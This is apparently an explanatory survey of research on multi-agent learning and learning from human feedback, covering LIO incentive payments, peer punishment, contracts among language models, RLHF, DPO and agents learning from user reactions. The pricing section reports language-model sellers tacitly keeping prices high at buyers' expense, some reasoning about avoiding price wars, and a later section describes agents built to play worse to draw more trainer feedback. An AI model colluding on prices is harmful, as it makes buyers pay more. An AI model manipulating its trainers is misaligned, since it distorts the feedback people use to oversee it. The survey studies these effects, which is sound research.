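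During training, all the companies shared one set of parameters and all the investors shared another. The PPO agents had separate parameters, which worked better for them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether rival firms would reach the same outcome if each trained its own agent.

### When cooperating agents harm outsiders

Cooperation benefits everyone in these games because everyone it affects is a player. But sellers in a market may cooperate by keeping prices high, which makes buyers pay more. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as learning algorithms arriving at prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude.

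The early evidence came mainly from Q-learning. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes studies by Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) in which sellers that learned independently reached such prices without communicating. But Q-learning sellers often need long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them.

Language models don't need this training. In a 2024 experiment that *Institutional AI* set out to replicate, language-model firms with a lasting memory divided the markets for several goods among themselves, even though they couldn't talk to one another.

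Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of seller in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In their main market, two sellers offer identical goods. The seller with the lower price gets all the customers, and the two split them evenly if their prices are equal. Each seller can usually gain by undercutting the other slightly, so competition should push prices close to cost.

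The researchers ran all 28 pairings of seven conventional algorithms for ten million periods each, and prices ended in the competitive range in 25 of them. Theory predicts this for some of these pairings. Two sellers that follow no-swap-regret rules must end up near the competitive price, so the rules that limit a shaper's gain also protect buyers. Ordinary no-regret rules don't guarantee this.

The clearest exception was UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose value is still uncertain. Two UCB sellers kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. UCB doesn't model its rival or predict how the rival will learn, so learning can produce high prices even when neither seller is shaping the other. PPO maximizes total reward over time, but it reached competitive prices in five of its seven pairings, so planning for long-run reward doesn't necessarily lead to high prices.

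Language-model sellers set high or low prices depending on the information they received. In one set-up, two sellers each received the full price history, including the rival's prices, and set a price every period. They kept prices high, and buyers got only 15% of the total gains from trade. In another, two sellers each received only a summary of their own results and set probabilities for different prices every 25 or 50 periods. Their prices moved close to the competitive price, and buyers got 95% of the gains.

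Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time, in a market where the sellers' goods differed, to find out which feature mattered. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the model produced probabilities instead of a single price. Either hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the excess over the competitive price.

It is harder to tell whether the language models were shaping each other. The notes they wrote with their decisions suggest that some were trying to. Among sellers with the full history, 94% of the notes contained ideas such as avoiding a price war or keeping prices high as an example to the rival, compared with 34% among sellers with only a summary. Sellers with the full history sometimes rejected a profitable undercut because they expected it to lower the rival's future prices, which is how a shaper would reason. But Bichler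 and colleagues warn that such notes may not reflect what determined a model's choice.

The sellers' behaviour is some evidence of shaping. In one run, the rival followed a rule that raised its price one step after any sale and lowered it one step otherwise. From the third period on, the model matched its rival's price, so the rival kept selling and raising its price. Both reached the highest allowed price in period 21 and stayed there. The model could have taken all the customers in any of those periods by pricing one step lower, but the rival would then have lowered its price. This was a single run, though, and the rival did not learn.

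The approach was less successful against a fast learner. One conventional algorithm that used its rival's prices in its updates stayed one or two steps below the language model's high price and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped charging the high price and both prices fell. High prices therefore last only if the rival also keeps its price high, or at least leaves the other seller enough profit to keep charging them.

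Rivals in a real market may use different models and have different information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that existing studies usually assume identical or nearly identical agents. Bichler and colleagues tested some mixed markets, but ran each only once.

In one of these, a seller with the full history faced a seller that saw only its own results. The seller with less information found that it still made sales when it charged more, because its rival kept returning to a high price. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, where the competitive range ends at about 0.13 and the maximum is 0.36. The seller with less information took 71% of the profit. It could have done this by learning only from its own sales, so high prices in this market required at most one seller to shape the other.

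When both sellers could see each other's prices, the market price stayed almost at the maximum. The seller with the full history held its price at that level. The other seller matched it two thirds of the time, went one step lower otherwise, and earned 66% of the profit.

Bichler and colleagues did not test whether a seller could have earned more by pricing differently while its rivals kept responding, but they propose such tests as a next step. These tests could also measure shaping if researchers deliberately changed one seller's prices and observed how its rivals' later prices changed.

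## Rewards, payments and sanctions from other agents

An agent can also influence a learner by changing the learner's rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player earns one point less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the other player pays 1.5 points for each act of cooperation, cooperating earns half a point more than defecting, and an ordinary policy-gradient learner moves towards cooperation. The payer gains three points when the learner cooperates instead of defecting, so it is still 1.5 points ahead after the payment. A fine of 1.5 points for each defection would have the same effect on the learner, but someone has to impose it. However, agents don't easily learn to pay or punish.

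### Why a "give reward" action fails

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game called Escape Room. Two agents start in a room with a lever and a door. An agent that leaves through the door earns 10 points, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls the lever. An agent loses 1 point for going to the lever or for going to the door while it is shut, and gets 0 for staying put. The best joint outcome is therefore 9 points, but the agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point.

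Suppose that the agent that leaves pays the other for pulling the lever:

| Payment | Lever-puller's net reward | Leaver's net reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Any payment between 1 and 10 makes both agents better off than if they had stayed put. Yang and colleagues capped payments at 2, so the lever-puller could net at most 1 point from a pull.

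Adding an action that gives the other agent 2 points is not enough for agents to learn such deals through policy-gradient learning, which credits an action only with rewards that come later in the same episode. The recipient has already chosen its move when the points arrive. It changes its policy only when it updates after the episode, and it may need many updates before it behaves differently. Within the episode, the giver loses 2 points and gets nothing back, so it learns to stop giving.

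### Learning to Incentivize Others

Yang and colleagues' method, LIO, gives each agent a second network besides its policy. This incentive function takes in what the agent observes and what the others have just done, and sets a payment for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, in which each one's reward is its reward from the game plus the payments it receives.
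2. Each agent updates its policy in the usual way, to increase this total.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase the following quantity:

own game reward in the second episode − α × payments made in the first episode

The weight α sets how much the cost of paying counts. To find the gradient, the method follows a payment's effect through the recipient's update in step 2:

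effect of a payment = change in the recipient's new policy per point paid × change in the giver's reward per unit of that change

If there are several recipients, the giver adds up these effects. Unlike LOLA, which has to predict the learner's update in advance, LIO measures the result after the recipient has updated.

A one-move version of Escape Room shows what the gradient does. Let the giver always go to the door, and let the recipient pull the lever with probability q and receive a payment p when it does. The recipient's expected reward is q(p − 1), so with a step size of 0.1, its next probability of pulling is q + 0.1(p − 1). The giver's expected reward in the next episode is 11 times that probability, minus 1. Raising p by one point therefore increases the giver's next reward by 1.1 and its present costs by q. With α = 1, the slope is

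1.1 − q

This is always positive, so the giver raises its payment. An agent with only a "give reward" action would account for the −q but not the 1.1.

If the recipient learned ten times more slowly, the slope would be 0.11 − q. At q = 0.5, the giver would then cut its payments, because LIO counts only the first of the many episodes in which the recipient's change of policy could benefit the giver. In practice, Yang and colleagues found that too high an α drove payments to zero before they could have any effect. They set α to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup, which made paying free or almost free in those two games. In Escape Room they set it to 1, but trained on the cost with a tenth of the usual step size.

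Pairs of LIO agents came close to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In Escape Room, pairs scored close to the maximum of 9 points, and groups of three, where two agents have to pull the lever, scored close to their maximum of 8. Ordinary learners stayed put or went to the closed door. Learners with a "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely over 20 runs, as did those of LOLA agents with the same action. In a version where only one agent could leave, LOLA succeeded in 2 of 20 runs.

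In a small two-player version of Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned the river while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected nearly as much as a pair that Yang and colleagues trained centrally on the joint reward. Agents trained with the other methods, which included a "give reward" action and a built-in penalty for unequal rewards, cleaned the river and then competed for the apples.

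Tests with scripted partners also showed what the apple-picker had learned to pay for. At several points in training, it paid more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training, it paid for misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed. Payments could be as high as 2 points when an apple was worth only 1, and they hardly counted against the apple-picker's own reward. The experiment therefore shows that payments can steer a learner into a role, but not that the apple-picker could have covered them with the points from its apples.

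LIO normally has access to the other agents' parameters. A version that estimated them from behaviour also solved Escape Room, though more slowly. It still needed access to the other agents' observations and rewards.

### When only one side can pay

In these experiments, every agent could reward the others. Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that could not give rewards. The two played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 0 and the other scores −3. The ordinary learner ended up cooperating, while the LIO agent defected.

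The ordinary learner needs a payment of just over 1 point to prefer this to mutual defection. At that price, it nets about −2, no better than under mutual defection. The payer nets about −1, which is what mutual cooperation would have given it, without ever cooperating. A payer that finds the lowest sufficient price therefore takes nearly all the gain, much as an extortioner does. (Payments cost nothing in this experiment, so the LIO agent had no reason to look for the lowest price.)

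An agent that receives payments can end up worse off than without the deal. In the version of Escape Room where only one agent could leave, that agent earned close to the maximum, while the lever-puller's average reward stayed below the 0 it would have earned by staying put. Yang and colleagues explain that early payments made the lever-puller very likely to pull the lever. As its exploration declined, it rarely tried anything else, so later payments no longer had to make up for the reward it lost by pulling. Garcia Segura and colleagues' language-model learner may have kept cooperating at a loss for the same reason.

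Agents in LIO can't refuse a payment. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some payments, depending on how the payer behaves. They leave open how to stop agents from using payments to exploit others.

### Help that nobody sees

An agent can reward another agent's help only if it notices the help. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied what happens when it doesn't. In their game, two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it so the second can pick it up. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so the second agent can't tell whether the first left the key for it or never touched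 it.

An agent loses no reward by dropping the key, so the agents have no conflict of interest. Yet with every method that Malenfant and Richards tried at first, the agents earned the joint reward less often than agents acting at random. With most of the methods designed for groups of agents, they almost stopped dropping the key. Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it held the key did not solve the problem.

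Adding each agent's own last action to its input helped only a plain policy-gradient method in which each agent learned separately. These agents did much better than random, although their success varied between runs. The other methods still failed. The policy-gradient method's network has a memory, so when the joint reward arrived, an agent could connect it with having dropped the key. The added input therefore helped the giver learn, but the recipient still could not see the gift.

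The value of dropping the key also changes during training, because it depends on whether the other agent has learned to use the key. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the gradient that accounts for this, which made success more consistent. The correction doesn't require access to the other agent's policy, but it assumes that an agent can separate its individual reward from the joint one.

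### Punishment by peers

Punishment has a similar incentive problem, because everyone benefits when a group deters bad behaviour, but the burden falls on the agent that punishes. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to make groups of learners punish consistently. They let every agent see all the punishments in the group, but not the others' rewards or policies. Agents can punish without that information, just as drivers can honk at a car without knowing its driver's goals.

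Each agent trained a classifier on this public record to predict, from the scene just before an agent could punish another, whether it would. The agent then received an extra internal reward:

- +α for punishing when the classifier gave punishment a probability of at least 50%
- −β for punishing otherwise
- 0 for not punishing

In the main experiments, β was twice α. An agent therefore gained by punishing what the group punished, and it also learned to avoid behaviour that would get it punished.

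One of the two test games has 16 agents that can replant berry bushes in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting mostly one colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. All of them have an incentive to eat rather than plant. Agents can also zap each other with a beam, which freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards takes away 10 of the target's points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps.

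Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier raised the share of the most common colour above 50% on average and earned more than groups without it, even after the losses from punishment. Both kinds of group zapped about equally often, so the gain came from whom they zapped. In the other game, where agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, groups with the classifier also earned more, but they zapped more often.

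Some groups of agents settled on planting blue berries, even though no agent preferred them. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned this pattern and the extra reward strengthened it. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games, such agents might learn only harmful or unfair norms.

The method also depended on details of the set-up. The researchers had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps to prevent the group's earnings from rising quickly and then collapsing. They suggest that once a behaviour disappears, a classifier gets no more examples of it and may stop identifying it as something the group punishes. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full record. Agents also changed colour according to what they had last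 planted or cleaned, which made offenders easy to recognize. Behaviour without a visible sign would be harder to police.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, asked whether a pointless rule could help agents learn a useful one. Their agents collected 24 types of berries worth 4 points each. One type was poisonous and reduced the value of later berries to 1 point, but only after 100 steps. This delay makes it hard for an agent to tell which berry did the damage.

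The researchers compared groups with no rule, groups with a rule against eating the poisonous berry, and groups with an additional rule against eating one harmless berry. In the groups with rules, an agent that ate a forbidden berry appeared to the others in a different colour. When an agent punished an offender, the offender lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15. When it punished an innocent agent, that agent lost 35 points and the punisher lost 20. An agent that couldn't tell offenders from innocents would therefore gain points from punishing only if more than 57% of those it punished were offenders.

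The rule against poison helped agents avoid it, because punishment could come much sooner than the poison's effects. Adding the pointless rule made agents quicker and more reliable at learning to punish and comply, and improved their results in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues had expected this because more rules give agents more chances to practise punishing. In the version they published in 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, they conclude that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms in general.

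In both studies, the designers rewarded agents for punishing correctly, Vinitsky and colleagues with an internal bonus and Köster and colleagues with points taken from the offender. Neither study therefore explains why selfish agents would punish when doing so lowers their own reward. Köster and colleagues fixed the rules in advance, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues' agents arrived at their own.

### A planner who pays

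A planner outside the game can make the payments instead. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) studied a central planner that rewards the players in two-player games to improve their joint result. Such a planner needs a budget, though it doesn't have to profit from the game. The size of the budget depends on whether the players would keep to the planner's chosen outcome without being paid.

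In the prisoner's dilemma, the players wouldn't cooperate without payment, because defecting always earns 1 point more. The planner therefore has to pay each player at least 1 point in every round for as long as it wants them to cooperate. That comes to at least 2 points a round, compared with the 4 points the two players together gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

The planner needs to pay less in the stag hunt, because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, hunting the stag earns 1 point more than hunting hares if the other player also hunts the stag, and 1 point less if not. If the planner promises 2 points to anyone who hunts the stag alone, hunting the stag becomes 1 point better whatever the other player does. Once both players have learned this, nobody hunts the stag alone and the planner no longer has to pay.

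When the players are no-regret learners, the planner's payments have a calculable limit. Each choice of hares now adds 1 point of regret, so a learner whose average regret shrinks to zero chooses hares in a shrinking fraction of rounds. The planner pays only when one player chooses hares and the other doesn't. If both learners meet the limit on ordinary regret given by Hartline, scaled to these payoffs, the planner pays an average of at most 0.27 points per round over 10,000 rounds, and 0.027 over a million. The limit on the total payment still grows, from about 2,700 points to about 27,000, so a fixed budget might run out even though the average payment shrinks to zero.

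This works only if the planner can see what the players do and the players count its payments as reward. The target also has to be an equilibrium without payments, because otherwise the players will leave it when the payments stop.

### Contracts and mediators among language models

Players also don't need a planner's budget if they agree on payments among themselves. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both sign a contract that requires a lone defector to pay the other player 1.5 points. Each then ends up with 1.5 if only one defects. Cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does, so both cooperate and neither has to pay.

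*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such contracts with three other arrangements, using six language models released in 2024 and 2025. The models played this game and three other social dilemmas, with instructions to maximize their own points. In one arrangement, a player could hand its decision to a mediator whose plan was public. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect if only one does. The models proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on them.

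Scores are scaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulated selection process, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent record | 0.32 | not calculated |
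| New partners, with their record and their partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an arrangement, all the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Selection then removed GPT-4o and made the average slightly worse. Under repeated play, mediators and contracts, selection favoured cooperation instead. The models' weights never changed, so these results are about which models would spread, not what a model would learn from being paid.

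Tewolde and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each type of arrangement, but so can constant defection. The proof doesn't show which equilibrium the models will reach. Contracts did better than mediators at first because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate, even when a good mediator was available. Records of past behaviour were less useful. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record.

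The ranking may depend on how the researchers implemented each arrangement. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that records might have worked better if the agents could have agreed on how to interpret them. He also warns that arrangements that help agents cooperate could help them collude against outsiders.

Contracts benefited some models more than others. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.56 because, according to Tewolde and colleagues, it was sometimes too generous. Its score rose to 0.80 after selection had reduced the share of models that sometimes defected.

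## How people's feedback changes an agent

A person can teach an agent by watching it act and pressing one button for good moves and another for bad ones. The agent could treat the presses as positive and negative rewards and try to get the highest total. But MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) explain in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this often goes wrong, because the agent can learn to repeat a cycle of actions that earns praise even if the trainer never wanted that cycle. People mostly use the buttons to comment on what the agent has just done.

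### Teaching an agent as it acts

TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, trains a model to predict the feedback a person would give for each possible action. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't consider the feedback it might get for later actions when it chooses, on the assumption that the person has already taken the action's long-term consequences into account.

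TAMER also assumes that the same action in the same situation always gets the same feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without stepping on certain squares. On the first two walks, the dog behaved badly, fairly well or perfectly, depending on the group. On the third, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. People rated its first step from −50 to 50, and the average was +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved fairly well and −10.8 if it had behaved perfectly. So people praised or punished the same step depending on what they expected from the dog.

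The researchers designed another method, COACH, for this kind of feedback:

change in parameters = step size × feedback × direction that makes the chosen action more probable

A policy-gradient update can use a trainer's feedback as the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent usually does. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action should get +5 if the agent nearly always takes the worst one, but −5 once the agent has learned to take the best one. The best action should also get less praise as it becomes usual, so the trainer can gradually stop giving feedback.

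This tapering can make TAMER abandon a correct behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, rewarding it many times in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. It then moved forward, because a single reward was less than TAMER had predicted, which lowered its estimate for staying still. With COACH, any reward makes the action more probable. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but the only trainer was one of the researchers. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later showed that COACH can learn poorly even from advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges.

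Because people react to the agent's behaviour, the agent can also influence how much they teach it. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this in *How humans teach agents* with TAMER agents that played Tetris. Some agents were designed to choose worse moves when their trainer gave feedback less often. Across all trainers, this did not significantly increase feedback, and these agents learned less than those that always chose the move they rated best. Among trainers whose agents learned to play well, the agents that chose worse moves got more feedback, but the difference was marginal and the group had only 10 people. In another experiment, people who believed they were criticizing a recording gave about as much feedback as people who knew they were teaching, and their agents learned about as well.

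More feedback doesn't necessarily make a better agent. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues showed some of their 51 trainers a bar graph of how uncertain the agent was about its moves. These trainers gave the most feedback, but their agents played worse than agents trained without the graph. Trainers who saw a graph of the agent's performance also gave more feedback, and their agents improved. People seem to have focused on whichever measure they could see. In *Social Interaction for Efficient Agent Learning from Human Reward* (2018), a study of 85 people by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, a leaderboard of agents' scores also improved engagement and performance.

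### From comparisons to a score

A language model writes too many answers for people to rate them all, so developers collect judgments on a sample and train a reward model to score the rest. Usually a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This avoids part of the problem with the virtual dog, because the rater compares the answers with each other rather than with what the model usually does.

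The Bradley-Terry formula turns scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, each option has a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model gave the rater's choice. The push is 0.12 if that probability was 88%, and 0.88 if it was only 12%.

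Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. The formula also has no term for who the rater was. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, A's score settles one point above B's, whether every rater slightly prefers A or two groups firmly disagree.

The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, typically with the following reward for each answer:

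score − β × log (model's probability of the answer / original model's probability of it)

The second term discourages the language model from moving far from where it started. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as probable loses 0.3 points. The reward model learned from a limited set of judgments, so the language model may find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Kongsilp (2026) notes in *Learning through Discernment* that optimizing such a substitute for the real goal eventually makes the real results worse.

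Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. For the policy that maximizes the reward above, an answer's score must equal β × log (model's probability / original model's probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so a developer can use this expression for the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implied scores then differ by 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that the rater prefers the first answer, so training keeps widening the gap. A related method, KTO, uses only a yes or no for each answer, such as a thumbs up or down, and doesn't need pairs. It makes desirable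 answers more probable and undesirable ones less so.

### Learning from the user's next message

Users who don't rate an answer may still react to it in their next message, for example by reporting that the code crashed or asking for a shorter version. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train on such messages without ratings or a reward model. The method relies on the model's ability to correct itself in context after seeing the user's reaction.

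The method works as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt, and the user replies.
2. The researchers add the user's reply to the original prompt, with a note that it is a future message that should guide the answer.
3. Without generating anything new, they compute the probability that the model now gives to each token of its original answer.
4. They compare this with the token's probability before the model had seen the reply.

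The learning signal for each token is

log (probability with the user's reply / probability without it)

A positive value makes the token more probable, and a negative one makes it less so. On average, this gives the same update as the soft-label distillation described earlier, with the model given the reply as the teacher and the model without it as the student.

In one example from the research, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains about the extra words. To use invented numbers, suppose the model gave the comma after YES a probability of 0.6, and the complaint lowers this to 0.06. The comma's signal is then log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, so training strongly discourages the model from continuing after YES. If the probability of YES only rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its signal is about +0.05. A single thumbs down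 would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct YES. The words after the comma may get a smaller penalty than the comma, because each token's probability takes the earlier tokens as given.

The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 real conversations, which contained around 50,000 replies to earlier answers. Higher scores are better on every test in this table.

| Model | General quality (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Following exact instructions (IFEval) | Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) |
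|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Olmo3-7B before preference training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 |

Qwen3-4B improved most in general quality but got worse at maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret the user's reply, which smaller models do less well.

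GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations, so the gains might have come from copying stronger models. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B only to reproduce the answers. Its general-quality score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so copying doesn't explain the improvement. The choice of conversations also affected the results. The 14,000 conversations came from a collection that other researchers had selected because the users' messages contained reactions such as complaints or requests for corrections. With a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B's general-quality score rose only to 50.7, and its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

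They also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. A simulated user preferred concise, casual summaries that a beginner could follow, and gave no ratings. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. In another run, the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. A larger model learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones. In each experiment, though, the same language model played the user and judged the results, so it is unclear how quickly a model trained this way would adapt to a real person, whose reactions may be vaguer and less consistent.

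When the user's next message was unrelated to the answer, such as an arithmetic problem after a request for an email, the training signal was close to zero. The model can still learn the wrong lesson from a relevant message. If a user asks for a more formal version of an email, training penalizes words like "Hey" and "Just", and the model becomes more formal in similar situations. The formula doesn't distinguish a lasting preference from a request that applied to one email, or a sincere reaction from an attempt to manipulate the model.

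### When learning from reactions decays

Kongsilp studied what happens when an agent trains on its own work for weeks. The agent, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store called WebShop. Each night, it trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp compared several judges. The agents initially scored about 13 out of 100 on tasks kept out of training. Each average below comes from four or five runs.

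| What decided which attempts became lessons | Average score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The agent's own judgment | 27.0 |
| The agent's own judgment after hearing the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| No learning | 14.2 |

Agents that judged themselves at first improved about as fast as those that learned from the true outcome, averaging a score of 55 after a week, but then they declined. In a separate set of year-long runs, agents that judged themselves after hearing the user peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5, while an agent that learned from the true outcome still scored 61. Changing the adapter's design did not prevent the decline.

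Kongsilp then trained a separate model to read users' reactions and decide which attempts to accept. The model's weights were frozen, so the agent could not change how it judged attempts. The second version of the model read reactions from simulated users who were sometimes polite about failure. One user whose agent had bought nothing thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the model gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five agents learned from between one and three such failures on the first night, fell to scores of 0 to 3 the next day, and never recovered. The other two avoided this and reached scores of 55 and 57.

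The third version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. Four of five agents scored 53 to 60 after two weeks but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, because clear approval was rare. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline, since other agents had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

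Reading the user correctly doesn't help if the user is mistaken. In a customer-service test, the agent had to change records in a database that the simulated customer couldn't see. Customers sincerely thanked the agent for tasks it had failed, and these failures made up 80% of the attempts the reader accepted. A model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 23% of the test tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. The signal used by Kleine Buening and colleagues would probably have the same problem, because the customer's thanks contain no evidence of the error.

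Even when the same model learned only from true successes, its score in this test fell from 23% to 13%. Nearly three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often. It improved on those but got much worse at telecom tasks, which it never practised.

Across 97 of the two-week shopping runs, agents with more failed attempts among their lessons ended with lower scores, but an agent that has already collapsed also fails more often. The first night gives better evidence because every agent began at about the same level. Of the 20 agents that used one of the readers, seven learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven ended with scores of 0 to 3, and none of the other 13 ended that low.

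In the shop, the agents mostly learned to complete the purchase, so those that collapsed stopped buying anything. More subtle skills may be less fragile, and larger models may judge themselves better. In the runs that used a judge other than the true outcome, agents also got a second attempt after a failure and were trained with DPO on the result, which may explain part of the difference.

### Lessons stored outside the weights

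Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how well an agent learns from feedback when it keeps written notes and its weights stay frozen. Each of the 97 tasks was a simulated conversation with a bank customer, and the agent could search about 700 documents for the bank's policies. After each conversation, the agent received feedback and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for in later conversations. It attempted every task once per round, for four rounds. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded across all four rounds.

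| Feedback after each conversation | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no stored rules | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Whether the task succeeded | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Whether it succeeded and, after a failure, the correct actions | 17.0% | 39.7% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without stored rules, compared with 5 when it was told only whether it had succeeded. Without corrections, the agent could record only what to avoid after a failure. But it repeated its successes more reliably. If it solved a task in one round, it solved it again in the next 88% of the time, compared with 65% with corrections.

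The rules seem to have helped mainly when the same task came up again. By the end of the first round, the agent had rules from most of the other tasks, yet its success rate in that round was about the same as without any. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own decisive rule. They argue that the agent wasn't simply storing answers, since the simulated customer's words varied and another model could use the rules. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with rules written by Claude, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with rules written by Mistral. These tests used the same 97 tasks, though, so they don't show that the rules would help with unfamiliar ones.

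All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition once. The feedback came from a program that had access to the correct result. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, by contrast, a memory system that used the customer's thanks as feedback would have recorded many failed approaches as successful.

### How far a change reaches and how to undo it

The same complaint can have very different consequences depending on where the system stores its effect.

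| How feedback enters | Who it affects | How soon | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message in the current conversation | The user in that conversation | In the next answer | Correct it or start a new conversation |
| Rule in stored memory | Everyone whose agent reads that memory | The next time an agent retrieves the rule | Edit or delete the rule |
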